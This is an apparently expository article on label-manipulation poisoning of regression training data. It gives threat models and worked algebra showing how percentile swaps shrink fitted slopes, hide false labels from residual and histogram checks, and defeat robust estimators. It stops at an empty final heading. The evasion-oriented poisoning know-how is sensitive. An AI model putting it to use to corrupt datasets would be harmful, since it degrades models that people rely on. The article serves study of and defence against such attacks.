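# Label manipulation attacks on regression training data and their detection

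## Regression labels and who can change them

Regression is the part of supervised machine learning that predicts numbers, such as the price of a house, the dose of a drug or the remaining life of an engine. A program learns from past examples whose correct numbers, called labels, are on record, and then estimates the number for new cases. In a label manipulation attack, an attacker changes some of the labels before training, so the program fits the false values along with the true ones and its predictions go wrong. Researchers class this as data poisoning, the general name for tampering with training data.

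Most work on poisoning concerns classification, in which a model sorts cases into categories, rather than regression. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, reviewed more than 100 papers and noted that the vast majority of the literature deals with image classifiers. The regression literature is newer and smaller. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, found one earlier study, *Manipulating Machine Learning*, by Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018).

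### Fitting a function to labels

A training example consists of features and a label. The features are the facts that the model may use, such as a house's floor area and age. The label is the number the model must learn to predict, such as the house's sale price. Statisticians also call the label the target or the response. Training selects a function f that turns features into a prediction. In linear regression, the function is f(x) = w·x + b, where x holds the features, w holds one weight for each feature, and b is a constant.

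The residual of an example is its label minus the model's prediction, rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ). Two averages summarise the residuals of n examples:

- mean squared error (MSE) = (1/n) Σ rᵢ²
- mean absolute error (MAE) = (1/n) Σ |rᵢ|

For four residuals of 1, −1, 2 and −10, the MSE is 26.5 and the MAE is 3.5. The residual of −10 contributes 94% of the MSE and 71% of the MAE, so a few large errors affect the MSE far more. If every residual doubles, the MAE doubles and the MSE quadruples, so percentage increases in the two metrics are not comparable.

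Jagielski and colleagues attacked four regression methods. Ordinary least squares, the oldest and simplest, picks the weights that minimise the MSE on the training data. Ridge regression, LASSO and the elastic net add a penalty on large weights. Ridge penalises their squares, LASSO their absolute values, and the elastic net a mixture of both.

Researchers use the same error measures to score an attack. They fit the model once on clean data and once on poisoned data, then compare the two errors on separate test examples. The comparison is sound only if the attacker has not changed the test labels. An organisation that sets aside part of a poisoned dataset as its test set will grade the model partly against false labels, and may see little sign of a problem.

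### What an attacker can reach

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, distinguish attackers who can change only labels, only features, or both. They study attackers who change both, as do Jagielski and colleagues, so those results don't show what a weaker attacker could achieve by changing labels alone. A label-only attack leaves every feature unchanged. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, point out that one advantage for the attacker is that the examples themselves contain no strange-looking artefacts.

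An attacker can alter existing training examples or add new ones. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, counts both as control of training data. Adding false examples is called injection, and most experiments on regression use it. The attack of Müller and colleagues falls between altering and injecting, because it takes real feature values from a substitute dataset, attaches false labels and injects the resulting examples.

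An attacker who only adds false records leaves all the true ones in the data, where they conflict with the false ones. Altering existing labels erases their true values, and an attacker can do this to every record in one region of the data, such as all those with very low labels.

Goldblum and colleagues describe outsiders who place corrupted data on the web for collection programs to find, and others who send samples directly to whoever assembles the dataset. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of crowdsourced medical data, where someone who controls a few devices can submit fake sensor measurements. When many institutions pool a dataset by hand, as with the records for dosing the blood thinner warfarin that Müller and colleagues used, each contributor can falsify a share of the data in proportion to what it supplies. Fewer people have access to the labels alone, such as someone who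 enters outcomes into a table whose other columns come from elsewhere, or a laboratory that returns only the measured result.

### Counting the false examples

Published percentages follow two conventions. If an attacker adds p false examples to n clean ones, the ratio of false to clean is α = p/n. The poisoning rate, the share of the final training set that is false, is

p/(n + p) = α/(1 + α).

If an attacker adds 20 false examples to 100 clean ones, the ratio of false to clean examples is 20%, and the poisoning rate, which is the false share of the whole dataset, is 16.7%. The two are nearly equal for small attacks (a ratio of 2% is a rate of 1.96%), but a ratio of 100% is a rate of only 50%. Jagielski and colleagues define both quantities, though they misprint the numerator of the rate as n. If an attacker instead alters k labels in a dataset of n examples, the dataset stays the same size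 and the poisoning rate is k/n.

Researchers disagree about how high a poisoning rate is plausible. Jagielski and colleagues observe that earlier work rarely went above 20%, on the grounds that an attacker can control only a small part of a crowd or of network traffic. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues respond that much industrial training data comes from sensors and connected equipment made by a handful of suppliers, so an attacker can use one vulnerability to compromise many devices with almost no extra effort for each. Both arguments can be right, since the first fits data from a consortium of independent hospitals and the second fits data from a fleet of identical sensors.

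### Knowledge and aims

A white-box attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning method and the fitted weights. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it in order to analyse the worst case and test defences, as Cinà and colleagues explain. Researchers use "black-box" less consistently. Jagielski and colleagues apply it to an attacker who lacks the training data but knows the features and the learning algorithm, and who collects a substitute dataset. Müller and colleagues' black-box attacker does not even know what kind of model the victim will fit. NIST reserves the term for attackers with minimal or no knowledge and calls those in between "gray-box", a category that would include Jagielski and colleagues' attacker. An attacker may also know the data and the model but have no information about the defence, as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume.

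With enough knowledge, an attacker can compute the most harmful changes. Jagielski and colleagues write this as one optimisation inside another:

max over D_p of W(D′, θ\*), where θ\* minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_p, θ).

Here D_tr is the clean training set, D_p is the set of points the attacker adds, and θ is the model's weights. The inner problem is ordinary training, in which the victim fits the model to both D_tr and D_p by minimising the loss L. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses D_p to maximise the trained model's error W on clean data D′. In a label-only attack, the features are fixed and the attacker chooses only the label values. Simple rules, such as swapping low labels with high ones, avoid this optimisation and require far less knowledge. To swap labels this way, an attacker needs to see and rank them but doesn't need to know anything about the model.

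Attackers also differ in what they want. An availability attack, also called indiscriminate, raises the error on all kinds of cases until the model is useless. An integrity attack, also called targeted, makes predictions wrong for chosen cases and leaves the rest alone. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues add a distinction that is important for regression. An error-generic attacker accepts any error, while an error-specific attacker wants a particular kind, such as overestimates. Someone who wants only the houses in one district to be undervalued is making a targeted, error-specific attack.

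The usual scores, MSE and MAE, don't measure the direction of errors, so a model that overstates every value by 10 scores the same as one that misses by 10 in random directions. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues and Jagielski and colleagues study availability attacks with generic error, so their results are of little help in understanding attackers who want to move predictions in one direction.

### How a numerical label differs from a class

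An attacker who changes a classification label can only replace it with another class. In the label-only attack of *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), labels are +1 or −1, and the attacker either leaves each label alone or reverses its sign. If the attacker reverses five of 100 labels, there are about 75 million possible attacks. Adding classes increases the number of possible attacks, but it remains finite. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) accordingly treats label flipping as choosing which samples to flip, at random or by some strategy.

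A numerical label can move by any amount in either direction, so the attacker has to choose which examples to change and the size and direction of each change. Earlier attacks on classifiers set the false label at the start and then adjusted only the features. Jagielski and colleagues adjusted the label and features together, and report that this significantly improved the attack. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) remark in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* that many robust methods for classification extend easily to regression. That may not hold against an attacker, because their survey is mainly about accidental label errors, and an adversary can deliberately exploit the wider choice of false labels in regression.

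Plausibility limits that freedom. Müller and colleagues assume a permitted range for the label because a value outside it, such as a room temperature of −400 degrees Celsius, would arouse suspicion. Within the range, the attacker can choose between a few large changes and many small ones. Moving five labels by 40 units each produces the same total change, 200 units, as moving fifty labels by 4 units each. But the squares of the changes sum to 8,000 in the first case and 800 in the second, and the large, isolated changes are easier to notice. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that an attacker with easy access to many devices will often prefer many small changes. A poisoning rate is therefore a poor description of a regression attack without the size and direction of the label changes.

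### How deliberate changes differ from random error

Labels are rarely exact even when nobody tampers with them. Statisticians have long studied how measurement error affects a fitted model. Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) compare the forms of this error in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*. They simulated a trial of iron supplements in pregnancy. The label was the woman's blood haemoglobin level, and the only feature was whether she received the supplement. The supplement's true effect was 6.9 grams per litre.

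The first simulation added a random error e to every label, giving y′ = y + e, where e was independent of the true label and of the treatment. The standard deviation of the labels rose by 75%, but the estimated effect still averaged about 6.9. The estimates became less precise, which raised the chance of missing the real effect from roughly 20% to 38%. A larger trial can offset this.

Errors with a pattern, by contrast, bias the estimate, and more data of the same kind would not remove that bias. When the measured value followed y′ = 1.05y + e for everyone, the average estimate became 7.2. When the 5% overstatement applied only to the women who took the supplement, it became 13.3, nearly double the true effect. The second estimate is so much higher because 5% of a whole haemoglobin level, around 120 grams per litre, is about 6 grams per litre, almost as much as the effect itself.

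An attacker can make the change to a label depend on its true value, for example by raising low values and lowering high ones, or on the features, for example by changing only one group's labels. It is impossible to tell from the numbers alone whether a change was deliberate. A badly calibrated instrument and an attacker can both multiply every label by 1.05, and the resulting datasets may be identical.

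### The main manipulations

Six manipulations cover most of what an attacker can do with a simple rule. The table applies each one to the labels 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, with a permitted range of 0 to 60. The label histogram is the distribution of label values, ignoring the features.

| Manipulation | What the attacker does | The five labels afterwards | Label histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile swap | Exchanges labels from the lowest percentiles with labels from the highest, for example the bottom 5% with the top 5% | 50, 20, 30, 40, 10 | Unchanged |
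| Flip to the bound | Replaces a label by the permitted minimum or maximum, whichever is farther from its true value | 60, 20, 30, 40, 0 | Gains weight at the limits |
| Constant shift | Adds the same amount to each chosen label | 15, 25, 35, 45, 55 | Moves sideways if all labels shift |
| Scaling | Multiplies each chosen label by the same factor | 12, 24, 36, 48, 60 | Stretches or shrinks |
| Random shuffle | Deals the existing labels out again at random among the examples | 30, 10, 50, 20, 40 | Unchanged |
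| Setting to a constant | Gives every chosen example the same label | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | Gains a spike |

In the table, the swap and the flip touch only the two outermost labels, and the other four rules touch all five. An attacker can apply any of the six rules to part of the data. Müller and colleagues use a flip to the bound and pick the labels closest to one of the limits, because those can be moved farthest. Jagielski and colleagues use a similar rule to set the starting labels of injected points. With labels scaled from 0 to 1, they either replace a label y with 1 − y or round 1 − y to 0 or 1.

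Only the percentile swap and the random shuffle leave the histogram exactly as it was, because they rearrange true labels without creating new values. The mean, spread and percentiles also stay the same, so a check of the label column alone will find nothing. These attacks change which labels go with which features, so that a large house now has the price of a small one. Even the shuffle differs from ordinary random error, because the error it adds depends on the true value. It usually raises very low labels and lowers very high ones.

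These two rules also require the ability to change existing labels. An attacker who can only add examples increases the count at some label value with each one, so they cannot keep the label histogram exactly the same. They can still keep its shape by giving the false examples labels in the same proportions as the true ones.

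## How changed labels move a least-squares model

Ordinary least squares has an exact solution, so anyone who knows the features can calculate what a set of label changes will do to the model. Put the features of the n training examples in a table X, with one row per example and an extra column of ones for the constant, and put the labels in a list y. The coefficients θ (the weights and the constant together) that minimise the mean squared error are

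θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Least squares computes the coefficients as (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X is the table of features, y is the list of labels, ᵀ exchanges a table's rows and columns, and ⁻¹ marks a matrix inverse. Because (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ depends only on the features, an attacker who adds δᵢ to each label i, with δᵢ = 0 for unchanged labels, shifts the coefficients by exactly (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀδ. Doubling every change doubles the shift, and the effects of separate changes add up.

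Predictions are linear in the labels too. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*, write each prediction as a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the features. In their example, a company predicts salaries from those of its current staff. Raising one employee's recorded salary by $10,000 lifts the prediction for a new case from $85,720 to $90,956, so that label has a weight of 0.52 in the prediction. A false increase of $20,000 would add $10,472.

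With a single feature, the slope is

w = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average of the feature. A label counts towards the slope in proportion to the distance between its feature and that average, with a minus sign for features below it. Adding 5 to every label therefore raises the constant by 5 and leaves the slope alone, because the pluses and minuses cancel. Multiplying every label by 1.2 multiplies the slope and the constant by 1.2. A swap of low and high labels does more damage, since it raises labels on one side of the average and lowers them on the other, and both changes push the slope the same way.

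### Leverage

The same formula gives the model's predictions for its own training examples, ŷ = Hy, with H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. Statisticians call H the hat matrix because it puts the hat on y. Its entry hᵢⱼ is the amount by which the prediction for example i rises when label j rises by one. The diagonal entry hᵢᵢ is the leverage of example i, the pull of its own label on its own prediction. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all the examples add up to the number of coefficients. With one feature,

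hᵢᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²,

so examples with unusual features have the most.

For ten examples with x = 1, 2, …, 10, the leverage is 0.345 at each end and 0.103 at x = 5 and x = 6. If the labels lie exactly on a line and an attacker raises the label at x = 1 by 9, the fitted line rises there by 3.1, leaving a residual of 5.9. If the attacker instead raises the label at x = 5 by 9, the line rises there by only 0.9, leaving a residual of 8.1. High leverage makes a false label both more harmful and harder to see. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* warns that raw residuals can miss outliers at such points.

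Leverage depends only on the features, so an attacker who can change only labels cannot create it, but can choose examples that already have high leverage. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, the attackers also set the features, so they could place false examples wherever in the permitted range the pull on the model was strongest.

### Ten points and two swaps

If every label equals its feature, y = x, the clean slope is 1 and every residual is 0. An attacker then swaps the labels of the first and last points, which raises the label at x = 1 by 9 and lowers the label at x = 10 by 9. Both points lie 4.5 from the mean x of 5.5, and Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² is 82.5, so the slope changes by −(4.5 × 9 + 4.5 × 9)/82.5 = −0.982. The new slope is 0.018, and the model predicts about 5.5 for every point.

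Swapping the labels at x = 5 and x = 6 instead would have reduced the slope only to 0.988. Both attacks change two of the ten labels, a poisoning rate of 20%.

After the first swap, the false labels are still easy to find because they have the largest residuals. The attacker then swaps the labels at x = 2 and x = 9. This lowers the slope by another 49/82.5 = 0.594, to −0.576, and changes the order of the residuals.

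| Points | Leverage | Size of residual after one swap | Size of residual after two swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 and 10 | 0.345 | 4.58 (swapped) | 1.91 (swapped) |
| x = 2 and 9 | 0.248 | 3.44 | 1.48 (swapped) |
| x = 3 and 8 | 0.176 | 2.45 | 3.94 |
| x = 4 and 7 | 0.127 | 1.47 | 2.36 |
| x = 5 and 6 | 0.103 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

An analyst who deleted the four points with the largest residuals would now remove four true labels and keep all four false ones. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw, 2026) describes the two effects involved, masking and swamping. In masking, outliers attract the least-squares fit so strongly that they can no longer be identified by their residuals. In swamping, regular values look like outliers.

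The off-diagonal entries of the hat matrix explain how the second swap hides the first. Raising the label at x = 2 also raises the line at x = 1, and lowering the label at x = 9 tilts the line so that it rises slightly more there. Together, these changes move the line at x = 1 by 2.67 towards the false label of 10, which cuts the residual from 4.58 to 1.91. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) reviews earlier work, which found that in general the degree of masking between two points depends on their residuals, their leverages and the off-diagonal entries.

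A common remedy is to leave out one point, fit the line to the rest, and measure its error on the omitted label. This works well after the first swap, when the error is 7.00 at x = 1 and 4.57 at x = 2. After the second swap, the error at x = 1 is only 2.92, while the clean point at x = 3 has an error of 4.78. When one false label is left out, the other three still keep the line from moving much. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (2010) describes leave-one-out checks as simple and effective when there is only one outlier.

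The overall training error is also misleading. Between the first swap and the second, the MSE on the poisoned labels falls from 8.25 to 5.52, but the MSE on the true labels rises from 7.95 to 20.5. Predicting the average every time would give an MSE of 8.25 on the true labels. Fitting these ten points by minimising absolute error, or after trimming those with the largest residuals, would give different results.

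### A rule for large datasets

The ten-point result extends to large datasets with many features, under two assumptions. The rule that follows is a derivation, not an experimental finding.

Assume first that the labels have a symmetric distribution with centre μ. The attacker mirrors the lowest and highest labels about the centre, replacing y by y′ = 2μ − y, and leaves the middle alone. In a large dataset this is a percentile swap in which the lowest label changes places with the highest, the second lowest with the second highest, and so on. Let T be the share of the label variance that comes from the swapped tails:

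T = E[(y − μ)², counted only in the tails] / Var(y).

Here E stands for the average over all examples, and Var for the variance.

The least-squares slopes depend on the labels only through the covariance of each feature with the label. The second assumption concerns that covariance. Among examples that share a given label, the average of each feature must be a linear function of the label, so that E[x | y] = μₓ + c(y − μ), with a separate μₓ and c for each feature. It follows that

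Cov(x, y) = c · Var(y).

After the swap, the covariance is c · E[(y − μ)(y′ − μ)]. In the middle, the product inside the brackets is (y − μ)², as before. In the tails it is −(y − μ)². The middle contributes a share 1 − T of the variance and the tails contribute −T, so

Cov(x, y′) = c · Var(y) · (1 − 2T) = (1 − 2T) · Cov(x, y).

The swap multiplies every covariance, and therefore every slope, by 1 − 2T, where T is the share of the label variance that the swapped pairs account for. The ten points follow this rule exactly. The first pair accounts for 40.5/82.5 = 49.1% of the label variance, so swapping it multiplies the slope by 0.018. The two pairs together account for 78.8%, so swapping both multiplies the original slope by −0.576.

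Banelli (2011) proved the central step in *Non-Linear Transformations of Gaussians and Gaussian-Mixtures*, to analyze signals that pass through distorting equipment. His theorem applies to a quantity X and an observation Y when the average of X for a given Y is proportional to Y. Any function of Y then has the same regression coefficient on X as on Y. This proportionality holds when features and labels are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows the bell curve.

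The size of T depends on the shape of the label distribution. For normal labels, the top and bottom 5% together account for 44% of the variance. The table gives the resulting factors for three symmetric distributions, the uniform (no long tails), the normal, and the Laplace (heavier tails than the normal). The last column gives the factor when the attacker instead shuffles the same number of labels chosen at random.

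| Share swapped at each end | Uniform labels | Normal labels | Laplace labels | Random shuffle of as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.46 | 0.12 | −0.19 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.02 | −0.30 | −0.56 | 0.80 |

If the labels are normally distributed, swapping the top and bottom 6.2% (approximately) brings every slope to zero, and swapping more reverses the slopes' signs. The exact pairing has little effect. If the attacker pairs the top and bottom 5% at random, each slope is multiplied by 0.14 instead of 0.12.

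### Why a random shuffle does less

The shuffle column follows a rule from research on record linkage, where statisticians join files about the same people and sometimes attach one person's label to another's features. In *A Pseudo-Likelihood Approach to Linear Regression with Partially Shuffled Data*, Slawski, Diao and Ben-David (2019) prove that, for independent normal features, mismatching a random share α of the labels multiplies the least-squares coefficients by 1 − α on average. The shuffle also makes the estimates noisier. At α = 10%, it adds noise whose variance is 19% of the true signal's variance.

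Swapping the highest 5% of labels with the lowest 5% does more damage than randomly shuffling 10% of the labels, for two reasons. First, the swap changes the most extreme labels. Even shuffling those labels among themselves would remove their relation to the features and lower the factor to 1 − T, or 0.56, compared with 0.90 for a random 10%. Second, the swap reverses that relation instead of only removing it, which subtracts T again and lowers the factor to 0.12. An attacker would have to mismatch 88% of the labels by random shuffling to do as much damage.

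Corrections for accidental mismatches do not carry over to percentile swaps. Bukke and Slawski (2025) explain in *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis* that mismatches often pull estimates towards zero, and that an existing correction method assumes mismatches occur independently of the data. They warn that violating this assumption can significantly bias estimates, and they extend the method to mismatches that depend on the features. In a percentile swap, however, the mismatches depend on the labels. The method also treats a mismatched label as independent of its features, which is false for a swap.

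### What the factor does to predictions

A least-squares model passes through the average features and the average label. A swap changes neither average, so the poisoned model multiplies the distance of each clean prediction from the average label by 1 − 2T. If the clean model values a house at $100,000 above the average, the poisoned model values it at $12,000 above the average when the factor is 0.12, and at $30,000 below when the factor is −0.30.

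The rule also gives the error on clean test labels. Suppose the clean model explains 80% of the label variance, so its MSE is 20% of that variance. Poisoning adds (2T)² × 80% of the variance to the MSE. For normally distributed labels, swapping the top and bottom 1% raises the MSE by a third, swapping 5% at each end makes it four times as large, and swapping 10% makes it nearly eight times as large. Shuffling 10% of the labels at random raises the MSE by only 4%, plus some sampling noise that shrinks as the dataset grows.

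Every slope shrinks by the same factor, so the ratios between the weights stay the same. If floor area had twice the weight of garden size before the swap, it still does afterwards, and an analyst who checks only the relative importance of features will find nothing odd. This result can also hold without the linearity assumption above. Thrampoulidis and Rawat (2017), in *Lifting high-dimensional nonlinear models with Gaussian regressors*, recall a 1982 theorem by Brillinger. It shows that if the features are normally distributed and the label is any function of a weighted sum of them, even a nonlinear one, least squares recovers the weights up to a common constant. They add that least squares fails when the constant is zero, which happens in a swap when T is one half.

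### Where the rule fails

The formula (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀδ is exact for any dataset if the model is ordinary least squares and δ is known. The factor 1 − 2T is a prediction that doesn't use the features, and real data can violate both of its assumptions.

Asymmetry in the label distribution is the smaller problem, because the same derivation works for any swap that depends only on the labels. The factor is the correlation between the true and changed labels, which equals 1 − 2T when the distribution is symmetric. If the labels follow an exponential distribution, which has a long tail of large values, swapping the lowest 5% with the highest 5% gives a factor of 0.16, close to the result for normally distributed labels.

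Features that are related to the label in a nonlinear way cause larger departures. Suppose the most expensive 5% of houses all have a sea view, no others do, and prices are distributed symmetrically. The covariance between sea view and price then comes entirely from those houses. Mirroring the prices of the top and bottom 5% reverses the sign of this covariance, so in a model with sea view as its only feature, the slope changes sign and keeps its size. Floor area would keep 12% of its slope if its average rises steadily with price. In a model with both features, the weights would no longer shrink together.

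Algebra also cannot establish which labels an attacker can reach in a given organisation, whether a cleaning step would discard or cap extreme values before training, or how often real features come close to the linearity assumption. Measurements of damage on real datasets answer some of these empirical questions.

### Why the label column looks normal

Swapping labels only rearranges them, so their histogram doesn't change. In the ten-point example, Σy stays at 55 and Σy² at 385 through both swaps. Of the sums in the slope formula, only Σxy changes, falling from 385 to 304 and then to 255. A check can therefore detect a swap only if it relates labels to features.

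The simplest such check is to measure the share of label variance that the model explains on its own training data. If that share was 80% and the labels are normally distributed, swapping the highest 5% of labels with the lowest 5% reduces it to about 1%. An organisation that has fitted the same kind of model before would notice the drop, but one fitting its first model might conclude that the features have little to do with the label.

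Slawski and colleagues propose a formal test for mismatched labels. It examines the part of the labels that no linear combination of the features can reproduce. If every label is matched to the right features, this part is random noise with a known normal distribution. If some are mismatched, it also contains signal from those labels. The test compares the observed distribution with the one expected from noise alone. The analyst must know the noise level, and when the signal is weak relative to the noise, collecting more data hardly helps. The test can detect that labels are mismatched but can't identify which ones.

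### Penalties, neighbours, trees and networks

Ridge regression responds to changed labels much as least squares does. Centofanti and colleagues give its slopes as (Σₓ + λI)⁻¹Σₓᵧ, where Σₓ holds the covariances among the features, Σₓᵧ holds their covariances with the label, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a fixed λ, the slopes remain linear in the labels, and the factor 1 − 2T still applies. A penalty that halves the clean slope in the ten-point example, from 1 to 0.5, also halves the poisoned one, from 0.018 to 0.009. The penalty reduces each label's influence but does not correct the damage. However, analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation, which means testing several values on held-out parts of the training data. False labels can influence that choice, and the slopes are then no longer exactly linear in the labels.

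LASSO weights are not a linear function of the labels, even with a fixed penalty. When the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, LASSO subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each feature's covariance with the labels and sets the weight to zero if nothing remains. A swap that shrinks every covariance to 12% of its original value can therefore remove features from the model.

A nearest-neighbour model predicts the average label of the k training examples closest to the new case (*Is Supervised Learning Really That Different from Unsupervised?*, 2025). Each of these neighbours has weight 1/k and every other example has weight zero, so changing a label by δ moves the prediction by δ/k if the changed example is among the k neighbours and has no effect otherwise. With k = 3, the first swap in the ten-point example raises the prediction at x = 1 from 2 to 5 and leaves the prediction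 at x = 5 unchanged at 5. At x = 3, the nearest-neighbour prediction is still the correct 3, whereas the least-squares line gives 5.45.

Decision trees also average labels. A tree divides the examples into groups, called leaves, by a series of yes-or-no splits on the features, and predicts the average label in each leaf. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024) point out in *Why do Random Forests Work?* that, unlike in nearest neighbours and least squares, the weights themselves depend on the labels, because training uses the labels to choose the splits. A false label therefore changes the averages and can also change the groups. On the clean ten points, a tree with one split divides them in the middle and predicts 3 for the lower half and 8 for the upper half. After the first swap, the best split separates the swapped point at one end from the other nine points. If that point is x = 1,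 the tree predicts 10 there and 5 everywhere else.

A tree that keeps splitting until each leaf holds one example reproduces every training label, including false ones, so its training residuals are all zero and cannot reveal a swapped label. Random forests average many trees, usually grown on different random samples of the data and with random subsets of the features. Curth and colleagues show that the forest's prediction is still a weighted average of training labels, but with the weights spread over more examples, especially for new cases unlike the training data. This can dilute the effect of an isolated false label, but it protects less where the attacker has changed most of the labels in a region, because the neighbouring labels are false too.

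Neural networks have no comparable formula. Jagielski and colleagues describe them as generalisations or extensions of linear regression, and the least-squares solution does apply in one case, when training adjusts only a linear last layer and the loss is the squared error. The features are then the outputs of the earlier layers. In ordinary training, the labels also affect the earlier layers, so a false label changes the features the last layer uses. A large enough network can also fit the false labels exactly, as a fully grown tree does. How closely it fits them depends on its size and on when training stops.

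## How much label corruption a robust estimator can withstand

In least squares, changing a label moves the coefficients in proportion to the change, so a single sufficiently wrong label can move them any distance. Robust estimators are fitting methods designed to change little when some of the data are false. Statisticians rate them by the breakdown point, the smallest share of false data that can drive the estimate arbitrarily far off. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) gives the two extremes as the mean, which has a breakdown point of 0 because one value can shift it without limit, and the median, which has a breakdown point of 50%.

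How much label corruption a regression method can withstand depends on whether the attacker can change features as well as labels, and whether the attacker sees the data before choosing the changes.

### Three robust estimators

Least absolute deviations picks the coefficients that minimise Σ|rᵢ|, the sum of the absolute residuals. It is the regression counterpart of the median. In *Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse Noise via L1 Regression*, Karmalkar and Price (2018) trace it to Boscovich and Laplace in the 18th century, before least squares.

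The Huber loss squares small residuals and takes the absolute value of large ones:

ρ(r) = ½r² if |r| ≤ T, and T|r| − ½T² if |r| > T.

The analyst chooses the threshold T. A large T gives nearly the same fit as least squares, and a small T nearly the same as least absolute deviations.

Least trimmed squares searches for the h of the n examples that a line fits best by least squares, and ignores the rest.

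The first two methods limit how hard a wrong label can pull on the fit. Each example's pull is xᵢψ(rᵢ), where rᵢ is its residual, and at the best fit the pulls cancel, so Σ xᵢψ(rᵢ) = 0. In least squares ψ(r) = r, so the pull grows with the error. The Huber loss caps the size of ψ at T, and least absolute deviations uses only the sign of the residual, +1 or −1. A label that is wrong by a million therefore pulls no harder than one that is wrong by a little more than T.

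The pull also depends on the features xᵢ, however, and neither method caps those. Suppose ten clean points lie on the line y = x, and an attacker adds an eleventh at x = 1,000 with label 0. The true line now has a total absolute error of 1,000, all from the new point. A nearly flat line through the new point has a total error of about 25, so least absolute deviations picks the flat line. An attacker who can change only labels can do the same damage if the data already contain a genuine example at x = 1,000. Least trimmed squares would drop the point in either case.

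This protection requires more data when nobody tampers with the labels. Karmalkar and Price cite an estimate that, with normally distributed errors, least absolute deviations needs about 56% more examples than least squares to reach the same accuracy.

### The ten points under each method

The table shows the three methods applied to the ten-point example, where x runs from 1 to 10 and every true label equals x. To "break" a method means to move its fitted line arbitrarily far from the true line.

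| Method | Slope after one pair is swapped | Slope after two pairs | False labels needed to break it | False points needed if features can change too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber loss, T = 2 | 0.57 | −0.74 | 3 | 1 |
| Least absolute deviations | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Least trimmed squares, h = 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

By symmetry, only lines through the centre of the data matter for the two swaps. After the first swap, a line with slope b has a total absolute error of 16|1 − b| + 9|1 + b|, where 16 is the summed distance of the eight true points from the average x and 9 is that of the two swapped points. The minimum is at b = 1, the true line. The second swap moves 7 units of distance from the first term to the second, giving 9|1 − b| + 16|1 + b|, and the minimum moves to b = −1. This is the line y = 11 − x, which passes through all four points with false labels and has a total error of 18, against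 32 for the true line.

A robust method can do worse than least squares when the labels are more corrupted than it can withstand. After two swaps, the MSE on the true labels is 33 for least absolute deviations and 20.5 for least squares.

An attacker who can write any value must corrupt at least three labels. The labels at x = 8, 9 and 10 are enough if the attacker places them on a very steep line through the true point at x = 3. Their distances from x = 3 add up to 18, and those of the other seven points add up to only 13, so fitting the three false labels always gives a smaller total error than fitting the true ones.

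Least trimmed squares still recovers y = x after both swaps because the six remaining true labels lie exactly on that line. Any other line can pass through at most one true point and the four false ones, for a total of five. With a fifth false label, another line could pass through six points.

Finding the best six of ten points means comparing 210 subsets. With 100 examples and h = 60 there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ subsets, and a computer that fitted a billion lines per second would need more than 400 billion years. Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues (2019) note in *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. Practical methods such as trimming and hard thresholding fit a model, drop the examples with large residuals and refit. These methods are fast but can settle on the wrong subset.

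### Attackers who cannot see the data

Some estimators provably tolerate false labels in nearly the whole dataset if the attacker is oblivious, meaning that the attacker chooses the changes without seeing the features. d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, assume normally distributed features and let α be the share of sound labels, which have only small errors. They prove that the squared error of the Huber fit is at most a constant times d/(α²n), for d features and n examples. If only 10% of the labels are sound, the analyst needs about 100 times as many examples as if all were sound, but the estimate still converges to the truth. If the sound labels have no noise at all, about d/α examples suffice, according to *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025).

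A one-feature model without a constant shows how w can be estimated even when most labels are corrupted. If y = wx + δ, where δ is the attacker's change, then y/x = w + δ/x. The feature is positive as often as negative and the attacker doesn't know its sign, so δ/x falls above and below zero equally often. The median of the ratios y/x therefore stays close to w. d'Orsi and colleagues build a fast algorithm from such medians, one for each feature.

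A percentile swap violates the assumption. With labels centred on zero and no noise, every swapped example has the ratio −w, so all the errors fall on the same side. This happens even if the attacker never looks at the features, because the change depends on the true label, which depends on the features. A random shuffle violates the assumption for the same reason. Among the simple manipulations, only a constant shift of randomly chosen examples satisfies it, and only for the slopes, because the shift can still move the model's intercept.

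The protection also disappears if the attacker can corrupt features. According to *Model Repair* (2020), the tolerated share of corruption can approach 100% when features are clean and changes are independent, but it falls to some small constant when features are also corrupted.

### Attackers who see everything

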